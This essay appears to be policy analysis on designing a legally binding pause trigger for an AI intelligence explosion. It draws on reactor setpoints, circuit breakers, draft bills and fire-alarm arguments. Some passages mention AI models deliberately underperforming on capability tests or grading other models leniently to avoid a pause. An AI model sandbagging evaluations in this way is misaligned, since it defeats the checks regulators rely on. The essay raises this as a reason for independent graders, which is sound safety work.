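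An unnecessary pause can also do more harm than the loss of a few weeks, because the public and the government may abandon the trigger. China gave up its circuit breaker after two days of halts. Suppose that each false alarm has a 10% chance of leading to repeal. With one and a half false alarms a year, the rate calculated earlier for three-month readings, the trigger would have only about a 62% chance of surviving three years. If an explosion came after that, a sensitive trigger might already have been repealed. US exchanges have followed similar reasoning. The MWCB Working Group rejected a lower first threshold of 5% because earlier thresholds had been too low.

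### Where the comparisons break down

Engineers can test fuel and simulate accidents before they choose a reactor's safety limit, but no one has run AI research at three times its normal pace to see what goes wrong. Forethought's 3x figure is a reasoned guess, and any error in it produces an error in the setpoint.

Reactor technicians also calibrate the same kinds of instrument repeatedly. The ISA standard calls for error bounds that cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Without assumptions about how errors are distributed, a one-sided bound that meets this standard needs at least 59 measurements. METR spent eleven weeks on one assessment, so 59 in a row would take more than twelve years. When data are too scarce, the NRC accepts a cautious estimate with documented reasons, and an AI regulator would have to do the same. The highest figure METR got by varying its methods was 2.9, or 1.53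 times its main estimate. Using 1.53 as the error factor would lower the setpoint only slightly, to 1.39.

The most serious difference is that an AI system can affect its own measurement. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, or grade other models' work too generously. In the reactor design the NRC describes, the protection system shares no detectors with the system that runs the reactor. An AI trigger likewise needs tests and graders that do not come from the developer's own models.

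A trigger needs a condition for resuming as well as one for stopping, because a paused laboratory keeps its models, chips and ideas, and its research can resume at the same dangerous speed when the pause ends. A nuclear reactor is different in that an emergency shutdown leaves it in a state that engineers understand, although it still needs cooling.

### Graduated thresholds

A series of thresholds avoids staking everything on one uncertain number. It could look like this:

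| Estimated speed-up | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.2x | Monthly readings, and a rehearsal of the pause |
| 1.4x | A two-week pause while evaluators check whether the speed-up is growing |
| 2x | A halt until an independent panel accepts the developer's safeguards |

A false alarm at 1.2x creates some paperwork, and one at 1.4x causes a two-week delay. The longest halt requires the strongest evidence. If the speed-up doubles every six months, it takes about three months to go from 1.4x to 2x, so evaluators would normally have time to act. Thresholds much closer together would repeat the Chinese mistake, and measurement error would make them impossible to tell apart. The lowest threshold can be close to the next only because crossing it has such minor consequences.

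Reactors also use movable thresholds. One trip in the NRC's manual stays about 10 percentage points above the reactor's current power. At 20% power it is set at 30%, and an alarm sounds at 26%. Operators must then press a button to raise the setpoint to 40% before they can continue raising power. They repeat this until the setpoint reaches its maximum of 106.5%. When power falls, the setpoint comes down automatically.

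An AI regulator could similarly approve each increase in the permitted speed-up, with a fixed maximum. Without approval, the developer would have to hold its pace. But approval could become routine, as it is for reactor operators, who press the button eight times in normal operation on the way from 20% to full power. An AI developer should therefore have to present new evidence of safety each time.

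Even with graduated thresholds, a sudden jump could take a developer past all of them before the next measurement. The developer therefore also needs to complete a separate capability test before using a new model for research.

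## Writing the definition into law

A 1.4x threshold isn't binding until a law specifies whose progress counts, who measures it and what a developer must do once the threshold is crossed. Existing texts on advanced AI mostly don't define the start of an intelligence explosion. Instead, they define superintelligence, which would probably come late in an explosion, or the size of a training run, which can be huge without any acceleration in AI progress.

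### Five things a legal definition needs

Suppose a law said only that "development shall pause when AI begins to improve itself". A company could reply that an affiliate does the research, that its AI merely assists people, that the improvement ended last spring, that nobody has proved anything, and that the law's authors had an older kind of AI in mind. To answer these objections, a definition needs:

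- a covered party, including affiliates and contractors;
- an observable fact, such as a score or a completed task;
- a time of measurement, so that everyone knows which months count;
- a standard of proof for uncertain evidence;
- a way to update the definition as the technology changes.

An observable fact is the hardest part of a legal definition to supply. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. The coalition therefore presumes that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors have to prove only the size of the training run and the lack of authorisation.

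A pause trigger can use the same device. A law can presume from a measured speed-up that progress has become self-sustaining, and let the developer argue otherwise. The presumption is needed because nobody can prove within a few months that progress has become self-sustaining.

### Precise rules and broad standards

"Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. People know in advance what a rule allows, but it prohibits some harmless conduct, and people can avoid it by staying just below the limit. A standard can cover situations its drafters never imagined, but people may not learn what it requires until a court applies it to them.

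Scher and colleagues use numbers where they can, because treaties with numerical caps avoid disputes over the meaning of words. Their example is a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft sets no numerical threshold for research. It restricts work that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to reach it. Researchers could reasonably disagree about what either phrase covers, so an international office would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited activities and answer questions about the boundary. Researchers who ask would get a clear answer, but they might have to wait for it.

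Vague wording matters most when a law can send someone to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials punish whomever they like. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty." In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. People who build a nuclear weapon know what they are building, but AI researchers may not know that a model will exceed human abilities until they have trained it.

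A drafter can avoid much of this problem by separating the trigger from the offence. The crime would be ignoring a written order to stop, rather than crossing the threshold itself. The definition could then leave some room for judgement, because a developer would receive precise instructions before anyone could punish it.

### Definitions of superintelligence

The wording of the Sanders–Casar bill changed during September 2026. An early summary covered AI that can, or could with easy modification, "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the bill's introduction on 23 September, the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A prosecutor could have argued that existing models already met the first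 version. The second is narrower, but whether an AI meets it depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose AI beats people in 60 of 100 listed domains, which is most of them. If the list's author merges 40 of those 60 into 10 broader domains, AI wins in only 30 of 70, or 43%.

Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, and either condition is enough. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to a summary on the website CongressDocket, a system must combine long autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains, and the potential to modify itself to escape human control. An AI system that outperformed everyone but could not modify itself would fall outside that definition.

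Neither definition would be met at the start of an explosion, because AI may speed up its own development long before it outperforms people in most domains.

The Sanders–Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill therefore needs no trigger, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to start the pause. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

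The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, also calls for an immediate prohibition. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The statement does not name a survey or a body that could establish that consensus.

The federal proposals have little chance of becoming law soon. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

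Existing laws do not define the trigger point either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the dangers they address mainly by the harm a model could cause, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer because it lists self-improvement and the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider as sources of risk, but it sets no threshold at which either capability requires a pause.

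### Definitions of self-improvement

A ban on "self-improvement" would cover some ordinary software. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers use the term for a model that revises its own answer, a model that trains on data it generated, an agent that rewrites its own code, and a system that conducts AI research autonomously. A chatbot that corrects a sentence before showing it to a user would count under the first use.

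*ReSI* (2026) cites a more careful distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, between systems that modify themselves without getting better, systems that improve within a fixed algorithm, and systems that improve recursively, so that each version is better at improving the next. Even the last definition needs a minimum scale. In AIDE², an experiment with AI research agents, each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the version that the system edits in the next round. A law without a minimum scale could treat a small university experiment of this kind like a frontier laboratory.

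Descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill mix several of these ideas:

- Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to "modify its own functions" among the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics".
- Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.
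- In the press release, Casar said it would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

An agent that edits its own settings modifies its functions without developing new AI, and an AI system can design a successor from scratch, which is new AI, without changing itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that recursive improvement can happen across a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, without any one program rewriting itself.

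It is also unclear whether a developer whose system meets the definition would have to stop or only report it. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these precursor characteristics, whereas Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

An older formulation comes from the 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. One of its red lines is that no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The words "be able to" can be read two ways. If the red line concerns ability, a model crosses it as soon as it could improve itself unaided, even if its developer never lets it. But if the line concerns only what the system actually does, a developer can avoid crossing it by keeping a person involved.

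*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the widest definition, which is AI helping with its own research and development so that better systems can help even more. This describes the process reasonably well, but companies whose engineers use AI to build better AI already meet it, so a law that used this wording would trigger a pause on the day it took effect.

### Five hard cases

A useful definition should ignore routine tools and catch a laboratory that no longer needs people's research. Five cases test whether it does:

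- Automated search: a program tries thousands of training settings, known as hyperparameters, and keeps the best.
- Synthetic data: a model writes examples that developers use to train the next model.
- Coding assistant: every engineer uses AI to write code, but people choose and direct the research.
- Smaller model: a large model trains a cheaper one to imitate its answers.
- Automated laboratory: AI does all the research, and a person approves each step.

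Only the automated laboratory should be enough on its own to trigger a pause. The other four can speed up progress, but their use does not show that progress has sped up.

| Definition | Automated search | Synthetic data | Coding assistant | Smaller model | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps its own development (*From AGI to ASI*) | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| AI can modify its own functions (Sanders–Casar precursor) | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
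| AI builds better versions without human input (Common Dreams) | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI can improve itself without human approval and assistance (Beijing) | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Superintelligence (Hawley–Blumenthal) | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Training and research limits (Scher and colleagues) | If large | If large | Depends on the research | If large | Yes |

The answers are interpretations, and a court might disagree with some. The answer for the coding assistant in the second row, for example, is "Perhaps" because it depends on whether the assistant can edit the software that runs it.

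The phrase "without human input" fails the most important test. In the imagined laboratory, each project needs three weeks of staff time, or about 120 hours. If AI took over and proposed 200 steps per project, a person spending 30 seconds on each could approve them all in 100 minutes. Human labour would have fallen by almost 99%, but the developer could truthfully say that a human had approved every step. As Burtsev showed, the feedback loop can be nearly closed while people still take part.

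A definition has to specify how much people contribute and at which point, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends. A regulator could count the steps at which a person changed the substance of the AI's proposal, but a company could raise the count by making trivial changes. A more reliable test is to remove the person who approves the AI's proposals and see whether the AI still finishes the research.

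The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop frontier training whoever did the research, so it covers the automated laboratory and, deliberately, laboratories run entirely by people. Its definition of a training run expressly includes large hyperparameter searches that update a model's parameters, so a developer couldn't exempt a big run by calling it a search.

The draft still has a gap. Its article on restricted research covers improvements to training methods, but the accompanying notes say the ban must also cover algorithms for running finished models. A laboratory could make its agents better researchers by dividing work among them more effectively, without changing any model's parameters. *From AGI to ASI* lists such specialisation as one route to recursive improvement, but a court that followed the article's text might allow it.

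Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban on research by existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In 2025 they thought this difficulty mattered less because it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Anthropic's reports of AI-led research in 2026 make that assumption harder to defend.

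### The legislators' call for a pacing framework

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had led the work on frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the frontier laboratories to act without waiting for new laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for the immediate creation of a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators do not regard it as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

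Their letter does not define a trigger, a measure of pace or a speed limit. The closest it comes to a condition is its request that the laboratories work together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race to build more capable systems. Even that would be difficult to apply, because capability has several imperfect indices but safety has no accepted scale, so there is no agreed way to compare the two rates.

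It makes some sense to leave the details to the laboratories, because they have the data and technical expertise. But companies that negotiate their own trigger could choose a number that none of them expects to reach. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to slow their products, and the letter does not address this. A law that set the threshold would avoid both problems.

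### A sample clause

The following clause is a sketch for the first, two-week pause:

*1. A covered developer is presumed to have reached the onset of self-accelerating progress if:*

*(a) over the past six months, its best models, released or unreleased, improved at 1.4 times the baseline rate in Schedule A or faster; or*

*(b) its AI systems, working without people, completed at least five of ten research projects that an independent auditor set under Schedule B.*

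*2. The auditor shall measure both every quarter. A missing result counts as meeting the condition.*

*3. The auditor's central estimate is sufficient proof. A developer may rebut a finding under 1(a) by showing that AI caused less than half of the increase in pace.*

*4. On written notice from the independent panel, the developer shall stop the training runs and research agents named in the notice for fourteen days. Failure to do so is an offence.*

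*5. "Covered developer" means anyone whose yearly research computing exceeds the amount in Schedule C, with its affiliates and anyone who does research for it using its unreleased models.*

*6. The regulator may amend a schedule for thirty days. A longer change needs the panel's approval.*

The last paragraph borrows from a draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets the head of the coalition's technical body make urgent changes that last thirty days. Keeping them longer requires approval from the governing council, where the initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Changing the definition under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would take longer because, according to CongressDocket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but Congress would have to approve it. A panel could act faster than Congress and would be harder to deadlock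 than two rival governments.

Suppose that the baseline in Schedule A is 15 index points a year. A developer would then meet condition 1(a) by gaining 10.5 points or more in six months, compared with 7.5 at the normal pace. The hard cases come out as follows:

- If automated search adds one point in six months, the developer gains 8.5 points, a speed-up of 1.13. The clause does not apply.
- If synthetic data raises the gain to 11 points, the speed-up is 1.47 and the developer receives a notice. This is the right result, because AI is driving the improvement.
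- If the coding assistant makes engineers much faster but experiments still limit progress, the score may hardly move. The clause applies only if the models themselves improve faster.
- If the smaller model is weaker than the one that trained it, the developer's best score stays the same. Cheap copies might later speed up research, and 1(a) would then register the change.
- If AI can run the automated laboratory alone, it should pass the test in 1(b), whatever the human approver does during normal work.

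The clause will sometimes give the wrong result. It would cover a developer that was only catching up with its rivals or had bought many more chips, until that developer showed that AI was not the main cause. It could miss the first months of an acceleration, and a model could defeat 1(b) by deliberately failing the research projects. The clause also does not establish that progress is accelerating by itself, so paragraph 1 only presumes it.

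Several decisions remain for the regulator:

| Left to the regulator | Limit that the law should set |
|---|---|
| The index and the method of calculating the pace | The regulator must publish both before anyone sees the scores |
| The baseline rate | It must be a number, with no later judgement about how much AI helped in the past |
| The research projects and what counts as completing one | Questions must be unpublished, and outside experts must judge the answers |
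| The amount of research computing that makes a developer covered | Developers must get no exemption for work recorded as experiments |
| What counts as "AI" when a developer disputes the cause | The regulator must give reasons and apply the same definition to every developer |

The definition of "AI" matters less here than in a law that bans particular systems, but it could still decide whether a rebuttal succeeds. If automated search counted as ordinary software, a developer could attribute part of its acceleration to something other than AI. Scher and colleagues use a definition so broad that they worry it might include spellcheckers. They made it broad because a definition limited to today's machine learning would encourage developers to switch to methods it doesn't cover. The sample clause measures how fast models improve, so switching methods would not by itself take a developer outside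 1(a).

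## Making the trigger a signal everyone recognises

A law can order a developer to stop, but a shared pause works better if companies, officials and the public all recognise the event that justifies it. If some of them see a 1.4-fold speed-up as the start of an explosion and others see it as a good year of progress, they will argue over every notice to stop.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not wait for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, because none will come. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In his account, the main purpose of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is,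 and he can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

Signs of progress in AI don't serve as a signal everyone recognises, because people can always explain them away. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. They could say the same about Go after AlphaGo's success, although Yudkowsky thought the program's methods were more general. He expects every later milestone to be just as open to dispute.

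Even leading experts can miss how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, but he produced one three years later. Outsiders know less than insiders like these, as they did about Anthropic's unreleased models.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the experts agreed AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. This is only an anecdote, but a regulator could usefully ask companies in advance which result they would accept as the onset of an explosion.

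People now speak about AGI more boldly than he predicted. He expected that even blatant signs would only embolden them to say it might be 10 or 15 years away, but in 2026 over a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing automated research, and forecasters publicly named 2027. Agreeing on when to act is therefore now a bigger obstacle than fear of looking foolish.

### The smoke-filled room

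Yudkowsky's argument draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room while white smoke came through a wall vent and the researchers watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Yudkowsky gives the main results:

- Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke.
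- Of eight groups of three ordinary participants, only three groups reported it.
- Of the participants who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in 98% of groups. The actual figure was 38%, so being in company made people much less likely to act. The samples were small. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the original report, in which the 10% was one person out of ten and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes.

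As Katja Grace (2021) points out in her reply to Yudkowsky, the participants who stayed said they had decided the smoke was harmless, not that they had been afraid of embarrassment. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied paying much attention to the others. Similarly, researchers surrounded by calm colleagues might sincerely conclude that a measured speed-up came from a faulty benchmark.

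Groups do sometimes act. Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from three places, in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of aggressive public conflicts. Intervention was most likely when the most people were present. Groups may respond better to a fight than to smoke from a vent because a fight is harder to mistake for something harmless. The early stage of an intelligence explosion would be more ambiguous, like the smoke.

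### Alarms as social inventions

Grace agrees that people hesitate to show fear, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Concern usually spreads gradually, as when one person mentions a smell, another agrees that it could be smoke, and someone gets up to look. In her example of the ozone layer, a few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few scientists and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, although others opposed them until the end.

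She also shows that real fire alarms often fail. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, but left readily when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace concludes that alarms work partly through authority and prior commitment. Writing an evacuation rule long before a fire doesn't make anyone look frightened, and neither does obeying it later.

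A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that people respond to alarms because they have practised since childhood. That suggests choosing a somewhat arbitrary AI advance as the signal and training people to respond to it.

Yudkowsky is probably right that no development in AI will persuade everyone by itself. But Grace's point that people build alarms is more useful to someone drafting a pause trigger, because the trigger is an alarm that can be built. Letting concern grow gradually is a poor substitute during an intelligence explosion, because AI could make years' worth of progress while people were still comparing impressions. Grace herself admits that this usual process is not obviously up to the challenge.

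### Common knowledge and the electronic-mail game

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose an auditor privately tells each of five companies that the speed-up has reached 1.5. All five know the figure, but it isn't common knowledge, because a company that stops can't be sure the others have it. If the auditor tells them all in one room, each company also knows that the others have heard it.

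Even if companies confirm the news to one another many times, that may not remove the doubt, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with his electronic-mail game. In a version with two AI companies, only Company A sees the measurement, and a crossing is less likely than not. If there is a crossing, A's computer automatically e-mails B's, and the two computers then keep confirming each other's messages. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Both companies gain if they pause together after a crossing, but a company that pauses alone loses more than it would have gained from pausing together.

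1. If B receives nothing, the likeliest reason is that there was no crossing, so B carries on.
2. If A sends its first message and receives no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation disappeared. The chance that it was the message is ε ÷ (ε + (1 − ε)ε), or 1 ÷ (2 − ε), which is slightly more than half. In that case B carries on. A would therefore probably be pausing alone, so A carries on too.
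3. If B sends its first confirmation and hears nothing more, the same calculation shows that A probably never received it. A would then carry on, so B does as well.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. If 1% of messages disappear, the computers will exchange about 100 on average after a crossing, and neither company will pause even then.

Real people would probably not follow the logic that far. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a player whose screen showed 17 messages would still hold back. But rivals who distrust each other have much more reason to worry about the last unanswered message. A public announcement avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a chain of private confirmations.

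### The threshold as a focal point

Companies also have to agree on which announcement matters. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. One o'clock would work just as well, but each person expects the other to think of noon. Economists call such a choice a focal point.

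A published threshold can serve the same purpose. Suppose three companies privately think that a pause should start at 1.3x, 1.5x and 1.8x. If an auditor reports 1.6x and there is no published threshold, two of them think they should pause, but neither can count on the third to join. With a published threshold of 1.4x, all three know when to pause, even though none would have chosen that number. The exact value can be arbitrary within the safe range, but a threshold of 5x would come far too late, even though it would be just as easy to recognise.

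A focal point helps only companies that want to stop if the others do, so inspections and penalties first have to remove the advantage of continuing while rivals pause.

### What AI researchers would recognise

Researchers did not share a focal point in 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and how to govern them.

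Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They agreed far less on which milestones to watch for. Coding ability came up eight times, demonstrations of autonomous research five times, and a large gain in researchers' productivity three times. One person would watch for AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code, another for a tenfold uplift, and another for models that people no longer understand.

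One researcher at a frontier company wanted to know when AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon, and thought it might take another five doublings. By November 2026, the best public models could finish week-long tasks with checkable answers. Nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen when AI reached this milestone, so it passed without a common response.

The participants were split on red lines, defined in the study as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. The central difficulty, a forecasting researcher explained, is that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger behind it. Others worried about enforcement, or about setting the line too early or too late. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and trustworthiness matters more than subtlety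 for a signal that rivals must all recognise.

Participants gave more support to transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Almost all participants favoured such measures, according to the abstract, but only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds, according to the results section. These findings are compatible, because a person can want both reports and thresholds. A pause trigger needs the reports whether or not people prefer them to thresholds.

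These results do not show how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, 14% of whom agreed to take part, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model classified participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place a year before METR measured Anthropic's speed-up, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

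### November 2026 as a test

METR's report of 5 November was the closest thing yet to an alarm, because it was a number published by an independent group, and people across the field knew that others were reading it. But they reacted to it in very different ways.

Eli Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project also shortened their forecasts, according to thezvi, and METR's report was the biggest reason. Together they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

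thezvi, who thought such revisions were months overdue, was surprised mainly by other people's surprise and made only minor changes to his own forecast.

Noah Smith noted on Noahpinion that deciding how much of METR's report to believe took a lot of guesswork. He also expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without an intelligence explosion, so he doesn't think the question deserves so much attention.

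METR's figure was public, but people did not reach a shared conclusion from it. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can always dispute the evidence. Even the people who were alarmed did not always mean the same thing. thezvi quotes a complaint from roon, who works at OpenAI, that some people use "losing control" to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

The reactions also support Grace's view that impersonal evidence makes concern easier to express. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, close to METR's 1.9, but METR's report influenced the forecasters much more. This was partly because METR also estimated AI's share of the acceleration and looked for bottlenecks. Its independence probably mattered too, since a forecaster who cites METR does not have to defend a company's description of itself.

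Anthropic's own determination five days later was a much worse signal, because it first appeared in an amendment to a share-offering document, written for prospective investors. Anyone could read the amendment, but a rival laboratory had no reason to assume that other laboratories had read it or would treat it as a reason to act. The filing's one advantage was that misled investors could sue. A law could keep that advantage by making developers liable for what they tell the panel, and could have the panel make the announcement.

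### Announcing and rehearsing the trigger

A signal that companies can act on together needs four things:

- A public number. The panel should publish each developer's estimated speed-up beside the threshold every month, including when nothing has happened. People then know where to look, and would notice a missing report.
- A named announcer. Only the chair of the panel, or a named deputy, should declare that a developer has crossed the threshold. Companies and evaluators could still publish their opinions, but nobody would mistake those for the signal.
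- Simultaneous notice. The chair should tell all developers on one call, where each can see that the others are present, and publish the notice at the same minute. An announcement after the stock markets close would leave less room for trading on leaks.
- A rehearsed response. Each developer should practise stopping a training run and its research agents, with inspectors watching, as stock exchanges practise their trading halts. The panel should publish the results so that companies know their rivals can stop too.

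The notice itself should leave nothing to interpret. An invented example might read:

*The panel finds that Developer X reached a speed-up of 1.5 in the six months to 31 March. The threshold is 1.4. Developer X must stop the runs and agents listed below by noon UTC tomorrow. The panel will publish its next finding within fourteen days.*

If the law required all developers to stop when one crossed the threshold, the notice would list every developer's runs. The notice should not discuss whether humanity is about to lose control, because readers who disagree about that can still obey the same instruction.

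### Whether false alarms would destroy the signal

People may stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Grace collected reports of people ignoring fire alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station. She left her Oxford dormitory for fire alarms so often in quick succession that by the last one she hardly worried about fire.

But she still left. False alarms destroy a signal much faster when people respond to it only because they believe it. Students in a dormitory also leave because the alarm is unbearably loud and the university requires them to. Likewise, a pause backed by law would not depend on each company believing that an explosion had started. It would still depend on public support, since legislators can repeal a trigger that stops work too often for no good reason.

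The panel can protect that support by stating in advance how often it expects its alarms to be false. Suppose that 5% of readings follow a real doubling of the pace. The cautious six-month test described earlier and the early three-month test both catch 84% of doublings. The six-month test raises false alarms in 5% of other readings, so about 47% of its alarms would be real. The three-month test raises false alarms in 37% of other readings, so only about 11% of its alarms would be real. If the panel had said beforehand that about eight in nine early alarms would be false, a false one would not look like a broken promise.

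The names of the measures should reflect this difference. The panel could call the two-week pause a "check" and keep the word "halt" for a longer stop that needs stronger evidence. After every check, it should publish what the evaluators found, including any measurement errors. If false alarms are much more frequent than it predicted, the panel should openly change the test before companies and the public start to ignore the alarms.
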